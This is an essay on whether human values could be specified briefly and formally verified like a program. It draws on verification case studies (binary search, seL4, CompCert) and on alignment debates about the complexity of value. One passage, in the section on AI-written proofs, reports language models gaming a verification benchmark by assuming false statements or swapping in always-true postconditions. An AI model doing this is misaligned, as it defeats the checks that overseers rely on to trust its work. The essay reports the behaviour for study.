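# Can a short specification of human values be verified like a short program?

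## What is being compared?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the program must do. The proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Chip makers, operating-system designers and cryptographers have used formal verification on components whose failure would be expensive.

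Some researchers who worry about very capable AI have hoped to extend this confidence to human values. If people could write down what they value as a short formal statement, perhaps they could prove that a machine acts on it, and then trust the machine as they trust a small program with a proof. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what a proof establishes in the easy case, so it helps to start with a familiar program.

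### A sorting program

Let C be a program that takes a list x of whole numbers and returns a list y. Its specification has two parts. The *precondition* P(x) describes the inputs that the program may expect, here any finite list of whole numbers. The *postcondition* Q(x, y) describes how the output must relate to the input. The claim to prove is:

for all x, if P(x) and y = C(x), then Q(x, y).

The obvious Q for a sorting routine, "y is in order", is wrong because a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies it. "In order" means that no number in y is larger than the one after it, and the empty list contains nothing out of order. The proof that this program meets the specification takes one line.

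The repair is to add "and y is a rearrangement of x", which means that every number occurs in y exactly as often as it occurs in x. Looser wordings still allow wrong answers. "Every number in y occurs in x" allows the empty list, and "x and y contain the same numbers" allows [1, 3] as the answer to [3, 1, 3]. With the full repair, each input has exactly one acceptable output, the sorted list. The claim still has a smaller gap. If the program runs forever on some input, it never returns a y, so the claim is trivially true for that input. People who verify programs therefore usually prove separately that the program halts.

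Experts can overlook a specification that allows an empty result, even for a program only slightly less familiar than sorting. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both inputs and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it did not require every common element to appear in the result, so the empty list satisfied it. An automated check found the omission, and replacing one "if" with "if and only if" fixed it.

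Suppose C sorts a list by setting aside the first number, sorting the rest, and putting the first number back just before the earliest number at least as large. We can prove by induction that C sorts every list. The empty list is already sorted. Inserting a number this way into an ordered list keeps the list in order, adds one copy of that number and removes nothing. So if C sorts every list of length n, it also sorts every list of length n + 1, and therefore it sorts lists of every length.

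A person can follow that argument and still miss a mistake. A *proof checker* is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic, and a *verified program* is one with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. The checker does not have to find the proof, which is usually the hard part, and it doesn't matter who found it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) bases its safety proposal on the fact that even a hostile and enormously capable AI cannot prove an incorrect theorem. That is true, but such an AI could still offer a correct theorem that does not establish what we need.

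Extra length can reduce confidence in a specification much more than in a proof. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, quotes a 2005 remark by MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the logic is consistent, he wrote, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. But no checker examines whether a clause belongs in a specification, so each added clause is another chance to write down something nobody meant. This is why a short statement of human values would be so valuable.

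The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. For the sorting program, it includes the proof checker, the consistency of the logic, the specification, and the *machine model*, which is the mathematical description of the computer that will run the program. Suppose the proof treats whole numbers as unlimited in size, but the real machine stores them in 64 bits. If the program compares a with b by computing a − b and checking the sign, the subtraction overflows when the numbers are far enough apart. The sign is then wrong, and the program sorts the list incorrectly. The theorem is still true, but it describes a machine whose whole numbers have no size limit.

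### Verification and validation

*Verification* means showing that a thing meets its specification. *Validation* means showing that the specification expresses what people wanted. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, put the difference as two questions an engineer might ask, "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" (They call the second topic validity.)

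The insertion argument fully answers an engineer's verification question, but no proof of that kind can settle validation, because what people want is not a formal object that a proof can start from. Lahiri's example is a request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One person wants [1, 2, 3, 4], while another wants every copy of the repeated number removed, leaving [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has a short, exact specification, and a programmer could verify a program against either. A program could therefore be proved correct and still not be what the customer wanted, and only the customer can tell which reading they meant.

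Validation therefore relies on evidence, and Lahiri describes a way to gather some before anyone has written the program. It starts with pairs of inputs and outputs that the user agrees are correct. A specification is sound if it accepts all of these pairs. The outputs are then altered to make them wrong, and completeness is measured by how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects. For example, the specification "the output is in order" correctly accepts the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2, 3]. But it still accepts the pair when the output is replaced with the empty list, which exposes the fault. Like testing, this method can miss faults that the chosen examples and alterations don't expose. This hardly matters for sorting, because correct outputs are easy to recognise and there are few ways to go wrong.

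### Values and plans

A *specification of values* is a formal statement that ranks or permits outcomes as people would on reflection. Nobody has one, but its form is fairly clear. In the literature it is usually a *utility function*, a rule U that gives each possible course of the world w a number, with higher numbers for better courses. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for instance, assumes a future AI whose goals take the form of a utility function over states of affairs. For each plan π, such a machine multiplies U(w) by the probability of w if it follows π, then adds up the results over all w. This total is the plan's *expected utility*, and the machine picks the plan with the highest one.

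A set of constraints would be less ambitious. It sorts the ways the world could go into permitted and forbidden, but leaves open which of the permitted ones is best. Another option is an *indirect specification*, which defines values as the output of some process instead of listing them. For example, it might define them as the conclusions that a certain group of people would reach after long reflection. An indirect specification can be brief even if the values are not, much as "the trillionth digit of π" identifies a digit that someone still has to work out.

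A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, meant to achieve a goal. Directions to the station are a plan, and so is "turn left whenever the road ahead is closed". Proving anything about a plan requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of the environment where the plan will be carried out. Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verified claim about an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. This has the same form as the sorting formula, with φ in place of P and ψ in place of Q.

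The paper's example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It dumps the dirt, cleans it up, and dumps it again. Like the empty list in the sorting example, this satisfies the wording but not the intent. The proposed repair is to ask for a clean floor instead, but this is weaker than adding the rearrangement clause to the sorting specification. With that clause, we can see that each input allows only one output, and that it is the right one. A robot could keep the floor clean and still drain its battery by noon, or block the door to anyone with muddy shoes. We could add more clauses to rule these out, but no argument like the one for sorting shows when to stop. Much of the disagreement over verifying human values is about whether anything could complete a specification of them as the rearrangement clause completes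 the one for sorting.

### How the question arose

The best-known form of this worry comes from an exchange in the LessWrong forum thread *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (the institute was later renamed MIRI). Wei Dai, who had published work in cryptography, asked how able a team would have to be before its attempt to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit reasonably well with what humans want, would do more expected good than harm. Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute, replied that a team with everything else in order should hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai still feared that people would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in its formal definition of safety. He said both kinds of mistake were still common in cryptography, despite decades of research into how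 to do such proofs.

Another participant, John Maxwell, asked why proofs about Friendliness should resemble proofs about ciphers, when proofs that algorithms are correct seem to fail much less often. Dai guessed that this was because people can test algorithms, which rules out the incorrect ones before anyone tries to prove them correct, and because it is easier to formalise what it means for an algorithm to be correct than what it means for a cipher to be secure. He thought Friendliness was even harder to test and formalise than security.

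Those two guesses explain rather well why people are comfortable trusting a sorting routine. Anyone can run it on a million random lists, and one line is enough to define correctness. The guesses also suggest that a short specification is not enough, since a formal definition of security can be short and still leave out something an attacker can use. Of Dai's two fears, proof checkers have greatly reduced the fear of a faulty proof, but they don't help with a wrong definition of safety. MIRI's own example of a faulty security proof is a four-page argument written for human readers, and machine checking is good at catching errors in proofs of that kind.

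Holden Karnofsky quoted Dai's comment in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) and thought it too mild. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why he would not recommend the institute to donors. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an AI far beyond human intelligence and had a formal argument that the AI's utility function was Friendly. In this scenario, the institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky put the probability above 90% that switching on the AI would lead to an outcome about as bad as that from an unfriendly AI.

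He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, and it is best read as a statement of how little weight he gave to checking. Behind it was the intuition that complex plans usually fail when there is no feedback along the way, together with a premise he borrowed from the institute itself, that even a small error would probably be catastrophic. Someone who expects a chance to notice errors and correct them has no reason to accept anything like 90%. Karnofsky's more lasting contribution was to pull apart what Dai had run together. He named three errors that could survive the checking:

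- The formal statement fails to capture the values that the programmers had in mind. This is "the output is in order" when somebody wanted a sorted list.
- The formal statement captures those values correctly, and the values themselves turn out to be catastrophic in a way that nobody foresaw. On a small scale, a clinic asks for its patients sorted by time of arrival, gets exactly that, and leaves a heart attack at the bottom of the list.
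- The utility function is sound but the AI's model of the world is flawed, perhaps in its starting assumptions or in how it matches observations to predictions, and the flaw stays hidden until the AI has already changed its surroundings a great deal.

Software engineers would call the first of these mistakes a wrong specification and the last a wrong machine model. The clinic's mistake is harder to classify, because the program meets the specification and the specification matches the request. But if a specification of values has to match what people would want on reflection, the clinic's request was a poor guide to its values. Asking the programmers whether the formula says what they meant is then not enough to validate it. This is largely why indirect specifications appeal to people.

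The institute did not dispute the difficulty. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, added in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that even if the utility function and the starting assumptions were both right, the AI's values could still change for the worse when it revised its ontology, the basic categories in which it describes the world. He also raised the possibility that the whole idea is incoherent, since no example exists of an agent that stably optimises the world according to a fixed set of preferences. His defence was that not trying would be worse. MIRI later summarised the position in a slogan, that a system proved correct might work and one not proved correct definitely won't. In the same post, MIRI concedes that no proof can give complete certainty, but it offers no argument for the strong claim that an unproven system definitely won't work.

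### Program, plan and successor

The exchange involves three kinds of proof that are easy to confuse. The proof about C relates a program to its specification. Both are finished texts, and the computer's designers can supply the machine model. Verification has had its successes with proofs of this kind.

A proof about a plan relates the plan to a world that nobody designed. Ordinary software is verified against a fixed, known machine model, whereas the designers of an AI system know its environment only in part. Russell and colleagues consider this perhaps the most salient difference between the two kinds of verification. They mention that one way around the problem is to prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. That theorem can hold even when the system's knowledge is badly incomplete, but the less the system knows, the less people can learn from the theorem about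 what will happen.

The remaining proof relates an agent to its successor. An agent that can rewrite itself or build a replacement may end up with different goals, and *value preservation* means that the goals stay the same. The corresponding task is easy for the sorting program. If C produces a faster version C′, we prove that C′(x) = C(x) for every list x, and the same proof checker works for both. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could prove its rewrites correct much as engineers prove chips correct. But an agent that relies on proofs to approve its own changes will presumably build successors that rely on proofs too, so it has to show that reasoning as powerful as its own is sound. Russell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot do this in the obvious way without becoming inconsistent, a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

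## How much confidence does a short verified program deserve?

Proofs about fixed programs have a long track record, which proofs about values lack entirely. Anyone who hopes for a specification of values as trustworthy as a verified program needs to know how trustworthy those programs have been and where they went wrong. One of the best-known failures is in a program of about a dozen lines.

### Binary search

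Binary search finds a number, the *key*, in a sorted list. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats this on the other half. A list of a billion entries takes only about 30 checks.

The precondition is that the list a is in order. The postcondition is that the program returns a position where the key occurs, if there is one, and a negative number otherwise. As with sorting, the obvious wording is incomplete. A program could satisfy it by overwriting the first element with the key and returning that position. So the specification also needs the clause "and a is unchanged".

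The program keeps two markers, low and high, which start at the first and last positions. As long as low is not greater than high, it repeats these steps:

1. Set mid to (low + high) / 2, rounded down.
2. If a[mid] equals the key, return mid.
3. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, move low to mid + 1. If it is larger, move high to mid − 1.

When low passes high, the program reports that the key is absent.

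The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every round of the loop. Here it is "every entry before low is smaller than the key, and every entry after high is larger". At first there are no entries before low or after high, so the invariant holds. If the invariant holds at the start of a round and a[mid] is smaller than the key, then every entry up to mid is smaller too, because the list is sorted. Moving low to mid + 1 therefore keeps the invariant true. The case where a[mid] is larger works the same way in the other direction. Because mid always lies between low and high, each round rules out at least one more position, so the program must halt. If it halts because low has passed high, every entry lies before low or after high, so none can equal the key.

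In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, the computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a binary search program correct and then tested it. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch, an engineer at Google, reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that it had a bug. Bloch had made the same mistake in his own version for Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

The mistake is in the claim that mid always lies between low and high. That is true of whole numbers, but Java stores these markers in 32 bits, so they cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If a list has 1.5 billion entries and the key is near the end, the first round sets mid to 749,999,999 and moves low to 750,000,000. In the second round, low + high should be 2,249,999,999, but that exceeds the limit, so the machine produces −2,044,967,297. Half of that is a negative position, and the program crashes. This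 can only happen with lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable in the 1980s. Bentley's machine model had the same fault as the machine model in the sorting example.

Computing mid as low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the problem, because no intermediate result is larger than high. Bloch's first repair for C was also faulty. It relied on what happens when the sum of two signed numbers overflows, and in 2008 a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves that undefined.

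Bloch concluded that programs must be tested as well as proved correct. But Bentley did test his program, and no list that fitted in a 1986 computer would have exposed the bug. A proof that used 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed it even then, because the step about mid would have failed. Testing is better suited to refuting programs than to showing that they are correct. In a quiz on binary search from Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, readers have to refute several plausible versions, which takes one failing case each. They then have to argue that version 6 is correct, and many passing cases would not be enough for that.

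Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he grants that they can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and he calls such a program safe in every sense. That claim is slightly too strong, because source code has to pass through a compiler and run on a processor, and Bloch's bug shows how an argument about source code can go wrong there.

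### A kernel and a compiler

The most famous verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges, so a single fault in it can do arbitrary damage. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of C. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including time spent inventing new tools.

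The main theorem is that the C code can do only what the specification allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group later extended the proof to the machine code, so that they no longer had to assume the compiler was correct. By then the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. The group still had to assume that the assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware all work properly.

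The specification of a kernel has to describe precisely how the kernel behaves, so nobody can understand it at a glance as they can with binary search. Klein and colleagues therefore proved that it implies some much shorter properties. One is integrity, which means that an application cannot change data without authorisation. They argue that these properties are closer to what people want from a kernel, and proving them took much less effort than the original proof. This makes validation easier, because a customer who cares only about isolating one application from another can read the short property instead of the long specification. But integrity has conditions, and it fails if whoever sets up the system gives two applications write access to each other.

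The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since it finished the proof in 2009. It has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and its assumptions about compilers and hardware. The project has an interest in reporting a good record, but its admission of defects in the unverified code makes the report easier to believe.

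Outsiders have searched harder for faults in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and they used a majority vote to identify it. Much of the work went into ensuring that each program had only one correct output, since the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation that make a program meaningless.

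In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Six of CompCert's silent errors were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not cover. One affected the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert's output treated it as false. Two further bugs came from the model of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction for PowerPC processors that put the number −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The model did not include that limit, which is much the same mistake as the one in binary search. The developers had left it out because they expected a later tool to reject such numbers, and it did.

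In about six years of processor time, the random programs exposed no bugs in CompCert's verified middle section, which rearranges code to make it run faster. I would not read too much into the six years, since the programs contained no strings, recursion or decimal fractions, but the same programs did expose bugs in this part of every other compiler tested.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another even when messages go missing and machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, feeding the servers bad network traffic and damaged files, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

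Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the study's term for the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server treated the result of a single call to the operating system as a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar's servers relied on the network never duplicating a message, so a second copy of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi also let a client hide an extra command inside an ordinary request, after which other requests got wrong answers.

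Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program. The last two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for example, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. If the request is "add one to the counter" and the network duplicates it, the counter can go up by two without violating anything the developers proved.

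Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none. They found many protocol mistakes among the known bugs in mature unverified systems. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study did not examine the core verifiers, so it provides no evidence of how reliable the verifiers are. The 16 bugs it did find were concentrated in the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools. That is useful because those parts usually came to a few hundred lines, and a test kit aimed at them detected 13 of the bugs.

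### Proving all the layers together

If mistakes tend to occur where verified code meets unverified parts of the system, one remedy is to verify those parts too. The essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains how this can reduce the number of specifications that people have to trust, even though it increases the total number.

Let P be a program and A its specification. Let L be the definition of the programming language, M the definition of the processor's machine language, and H the design of the processor. We prove three things:

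- P satisfies A if it runs as L describes.
- The compiler turns any program into machine code that behaves, according to M, as the original behaves according to L.
- H carries out machine code as M describes.

It follows that H satisfies A when it runs the compiled version of P. L and M were steps toward this conclusion but do not appear in it, so an auditor who wants to know what has been established does not have to read them. This saves a lot of work, since the definition of a popular programming language can fill a book while A might take a page.

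Suppose L wrongly gives the language unlimited whole numbers. Bentley's proof about binary search then succeeds, but the proof about the compiler fails because 32-bit addition does not always produce the sums that L specifies. If we correct L to match the machine, the compiler proof succeeds and the binary search proof fails at the calculation of mid, so in either case a failed proof reveals the problem before the program runs.

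This only works if both proofs use the same L. In the essay's example, a program reads the 101st element of a list of 100. The read returns a safe default value under the programmer's definition of the language, but its result is undefined under the compiler's definition, so the compiler may do anything, including remove the programmer's safety checks. Each proof is fine by itself, but anyone who tried to join them would discover the disagreement.

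The essay describes a working example, a lightbulb that people control over the Internet. One proof covers all the digital parts of the system, from the program down to the processor, which runs on a reconfigurable chip. The trusted base contains only the proof checker and the specifications at the top and bottom. The top specification has to describe which messages may switch the light on or off, and the bottom one has to describe how the hardware design language behaves. The theorem doesn't cover the physical chip, the wiring or the bulb. A related project verified the software for a garage door that only the holder of a secret key can open over the Internet. Its theorem would still be true if a thief copied the key and opened the door.

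L and M drop out of the trusted base only for the properties that A covers. If A does not cover timing, the proof will not rule out timing mistakes in L or M. Joining the layers is also hard in practice. For seL4, Klein and colleagues passed part of the machine-code proof to automatic solvers outside their main proof system, so the result is not strictly one theorem checked in one system.

The essay suggests that the lesson may carry over to AI systems that improve themselves, though it accepts that the top specification would still be hard to get right. This is the main difficulty for human values, because a specification of values would be the top layer, and adding more verified layers underneath does not remove it from the trusted base.

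### Two old objections

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program proofs could never earn the trust that mathematicians give to theorems. Mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, simplified it, taught it and used the result elsewhere. Proofs about programs are long and boring, so nobody does this with them. The three also doubted that methods that worked on small textbook programs would scale to real systems.

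*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) was right that people wouldn't read proofs of programs, as the seL4 proof suggests, since it would be half a metre thick if printed. But a proof checker checks every line, and people can examine the checker instead. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, puts the size of a checker at about 300 lines of Python. Programmers can scrutinise that, and every proof they run through it gives them another chance to notice something odd. The 1979 paper's doubt about scale has held up better. The seL4 group has kept its proof up to date through years of changes to the kernel, but the kernel's 10,000 lines are still few beside the millions in an ordinary operating system. The argument about social processes also still applies to specifications, because no checker can read them for us, and only an interested reader would notice an omission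 like IronFleet's missing clause.

James Fetzer raised a more philosophical objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). People can prove things about a program on paper because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. We have to observe a particular machine to learn whether it behaves as its mathematical description requires, so no proof can guarantee what the machine will do.

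The usual reply is that this is correct and that careful verifiers don't claim otherwise. They prove that the program works if certain assumptions hold, and they list those assumptions, as Klein and colleagues do. Such a theorem is still useful because somebody who trusts the proof can spend all their testing time on the assumptions. Some of these, such as the correctness of a common processor, are already being tested by everyone else who uses it.

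Fetzer's point matters more when the assumptions are poor. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, gives a modern example in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He warns that people who reason about neural networks sometimes treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, and he thinks this makes their conclusions irrelevant. Bentley made the same mistake, but here the rounding happens billions of times.

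### Programs and proofs written by AI

Verifying one small kernel took 25 person-years, and the amount of work involved has kept verification rare. AI systems may change this by writing both the programs and the proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages between attempts. The tasks were in three languages for verified programming, and most needed fewer than 100 lines.

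| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The figures Tegmark gave in a November 2025 talk, 82%, 44% and 27%, are from the right-hand column, which pools the results of nine models. Pooling is reasonable because a user can run all nine and keep whatever the checker accepts, but no single model did as well. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus is harder than Dafny partly because Verus proofs have to deal with overflow. So some of the extra difficulty comes from catching bugs like the one in binary search.

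Some models also produced code meant to pass verification without a proof that the program was correct. Verification languages let a programmer assume a statement and prove it later. A model can use this to assume something false, from which anything can be proved. It can also replace the postcondition with one that is always true. The researchers had to block both tricks.

Some results from 2026 are better, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that combining automatic solvers with step-by-step proof raised the success rate on one set of Lean tasks from 15% to 55% at small computing budgets. *VeriContest* (2026) used problems from programming competitions and measured each stage separately. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and an adequate specification for 57.2%. Given both the specification and the code,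 it found a proof for 13.8%. Starting from a description in English, it got all three right for 6.8%.

The low success rate for proofs is inconvenient but not dangerous, because the checker rejects a failed proof and the user knows that it failed. The user gets no such warning when the specification is wrong.

In August, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 whole Lean projects containing 2,705 specifications. An agent passed a project only if it wrote all the missing code and proved every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects. Every agent failed on the same ten, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for proofs. The agents did worst where a proof depended on several parts of a project at once. They tended to work on each specification separately, without building up the shared intermediate results that a large proof needs. Still,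 completing 27 whole projects is a considerable advance on verifying single functions of under 100 lines, and 25 person-years is probably no longer a good guide to how much work the next small kernel will take.

### What earns the confidence

In all of these cases, the verified parts behaved as their developers had proved they would. Outsiders searched CompCert's middle section and the three distributed protocols for a long time and found no bugs. This is strong evidence that machine-checked proofs can be trusted for what they cover. It is much weaker evidence that whole systems can be trusted, because almost all of these systems failed outside the verified parts.

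The length of the program seems to matter little. A binary search of about a dozen lines failed, while several thousand verified lines of seL4 have held up. The length of the specification matters more, because people can read all of a short one and notice what is missing. They can still miss something, as IronFleet's developers did when they overlooked a clause that users would want.

Knowing the machine also helps justify confidence in a verified program. Processors come with manuals, and a designer chose the width of every field, so when a machine model is wrong, someone can look up the right answer and fix the model permanently. The proof checker is small, and the same one can check thousands of unrelated proofs.

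The other source of confidence is repeated use. Binary search ran for years on many lists before one was long enough to crash it, and then Bloch fixed one line. CompCert's developer extended the proof to more of the front end after outsiders found bugs there. The seL4 project runs hundreds of tests after every code change, and some of them check whether the specification describes what the developers intended. In each case, people could find a mistake in the trusted base by watching the program fail, and the failure did little enough harm that they could correct the mistake and carry on.

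## Can human values be stated briefly at all?

A specification of values would have to be short for people to check it by reading it. Many AI safety researchers doubt that a short one exists, and whether they are right depends partly on what counts as short.

### Measuring length

The *description length* of something is the number of bits in the shortest statement of it in a fixed language. If the language is a programming language and the statement is a program that prints the thing, mathematicians call this number its Kolmogorov complexity:

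K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x.

A billion zeros have a very small K, because a one-line loop prints them. So do the first billion digits of π, although they look random. A record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself.

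Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other, but that amount can be large. A language with a single symbol for "whatever people value" would express human values in one symbol, but only by moving all the length into the symbol's definition. A fair measurement has to include that definition, which would also be part of the trusted base.

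### The case that values are long

The *complexity-of-value thesis* is that no short statement lists what people value. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states more exactly that there is no practical, acceptable and reliably knowable way to give an AI simple preferences that would lead it to achieve enough of the value that is possible. The thesis applies to preferences about outcomes, such as "maximise happiness", in an AI that gets no further information from humans once it is finished. It does not cover instructions such as "find out what people want and do that".

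Arbital's evidence begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The list has 18 groups of entries, including health, truth, friendship, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. These values don't seem to reduce to one another. More freedom often makes people happier, so a weak AI whose only goal was happiness might give people a little more freedom. A powerful one would look for whatever produced the most happiness, and might settle on a vast number of brains fixed at maximum pleasure, with no freedom at all.

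Single entries on the list also need long descriptions. Suppose we try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. It first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. We correct it, and it proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a convincing simulation. We explain that relationships should be real, and it asks what makes a relationship good. Each correction adds a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones.

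Yudkowsky argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that Friendly AI is possible, but that none of the simple designs people usually propose would achieve it. He recommended that designers start from detailed learning of human values. One proposal he criticised, discussed in *Magical Categories*, was made by Bill Hibbard in 2001. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that a machine with these values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser good enough to avoid that mistake. Hibbard may be right, but a recogniser that good would contain a great deal of learned data, so it would not be a short statement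 of what people value.

Yudkowsky also argues that value is *fragile*: a small omission can destroy nearly all of it. If an AI learned every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Forum readers of the paper's longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, disputed this example. One argued that any efficient machine shows something like boredom, because it has to explore when it doesn't know where the best options are. That holds while there is something left to find, but the machine has no reason to keep exploring afterwards. In Arbital's example of fragility, an exact specification takes 1,000 bytes, and an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it.

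Arbital offers a mathematical reason to expect attempts at compression to fail, which is that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990 bytes. This is true but greatly understated, because 1 in 1,024 is the figure for saving ten bits, and only about one string in 10^24 can be shortened by ten bytes. Both figures tell us little about human values, because they apply to strings picked at random. Human values came from a physical process, as the digits of π come from a formula, and such things are often far more compressible than they look.

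People with complicated values might still choose a simple future, as *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues. If they did, somebody could write a short description of that future and give it to a machine, but they would first have to know that the description was right. A commenter on Arbital's entry thinks this is the question that matters. He argues that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, we would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one definition of that goal. On this view, a short specification is useless until people are confident in it, and complexity is only one reason they might not be.

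### Genes and upbringing

The strongest evidence against the thesis is that every person grows from a fairly small amount of inherited information. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the total is about 750 megabytes. Much of that concerns body parts such as the liver and toes, and the innate part of what people value has to fit into the rest.

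The innate part of human values may be quite simple. *ricraz's shortform*, a series of short forum posts and comments, describes how a baby's values might develop. The baby turns round, finds some juice and drinks it, and an inborn reward signal strengthens the habits that led to the juice. The reward system responds to many things, so many such habits grow at once and gradually become separate values. If this is right, a modest set of rewards and a learning rule can produce values as varied as those on Frankena's list.

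Natural selection is an even shorter generator. It favours only *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how well an organism and its relatives pass on their genes. *Thou Art Godshatter* explains that evolution gave people many other motives partly because no brain could aim at genetic fitness before somebody had the concept, which happened less than two centuries ago. Hardly anyone today would accept genetic fitness as a statement of human values, and people who use contraception act against it. A short, accurate description of what produced our values can therefore be a very bad description of the values themselves.

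Someone who wants a short specification would have to treat the generator as a program to run. Let D be the process of human development, g a genome and e everything that happens to a person while growing up. The person's values are V = D(g, e), and

K(V) ≤ K(D) + K(g) + K(e) + a small overhead.

The bound is correct, but it is useful only if e is short. A forum member's question to the designer of another indirect scheme, recorded in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, suggests that it isn't. He thought that people's fundamental norms leave their actual moral views largely undetermined, and that those views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially competition for status. If so, two people with the same genome could have quite different values, and a specification that left out e would not determine which values each person had.

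Even if any ordinary childhood would do, we would need a formal description of one, including the parents, whose values came from their own genes and upbringing. Simulating history from the beginning could end this regress. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine with only 100 internal states that replays evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. Its rules would fit on a few pages, so if such a machine existed, human values would have a very small K. But running it would take an impractical amount of computing power and might cause enormous suffering among the simulated creatures. Arbital's thesis avoids this counterexample by requiring methods to be practical and acceptable.

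Even if human values have a very short generator, its shortness would not make mistakes in the specification easy to spot. No one could read a genome, or the rules of that 100-state machine, and see whether friendship was missing. They would have to run it and look at what came out.

### Pointing at values

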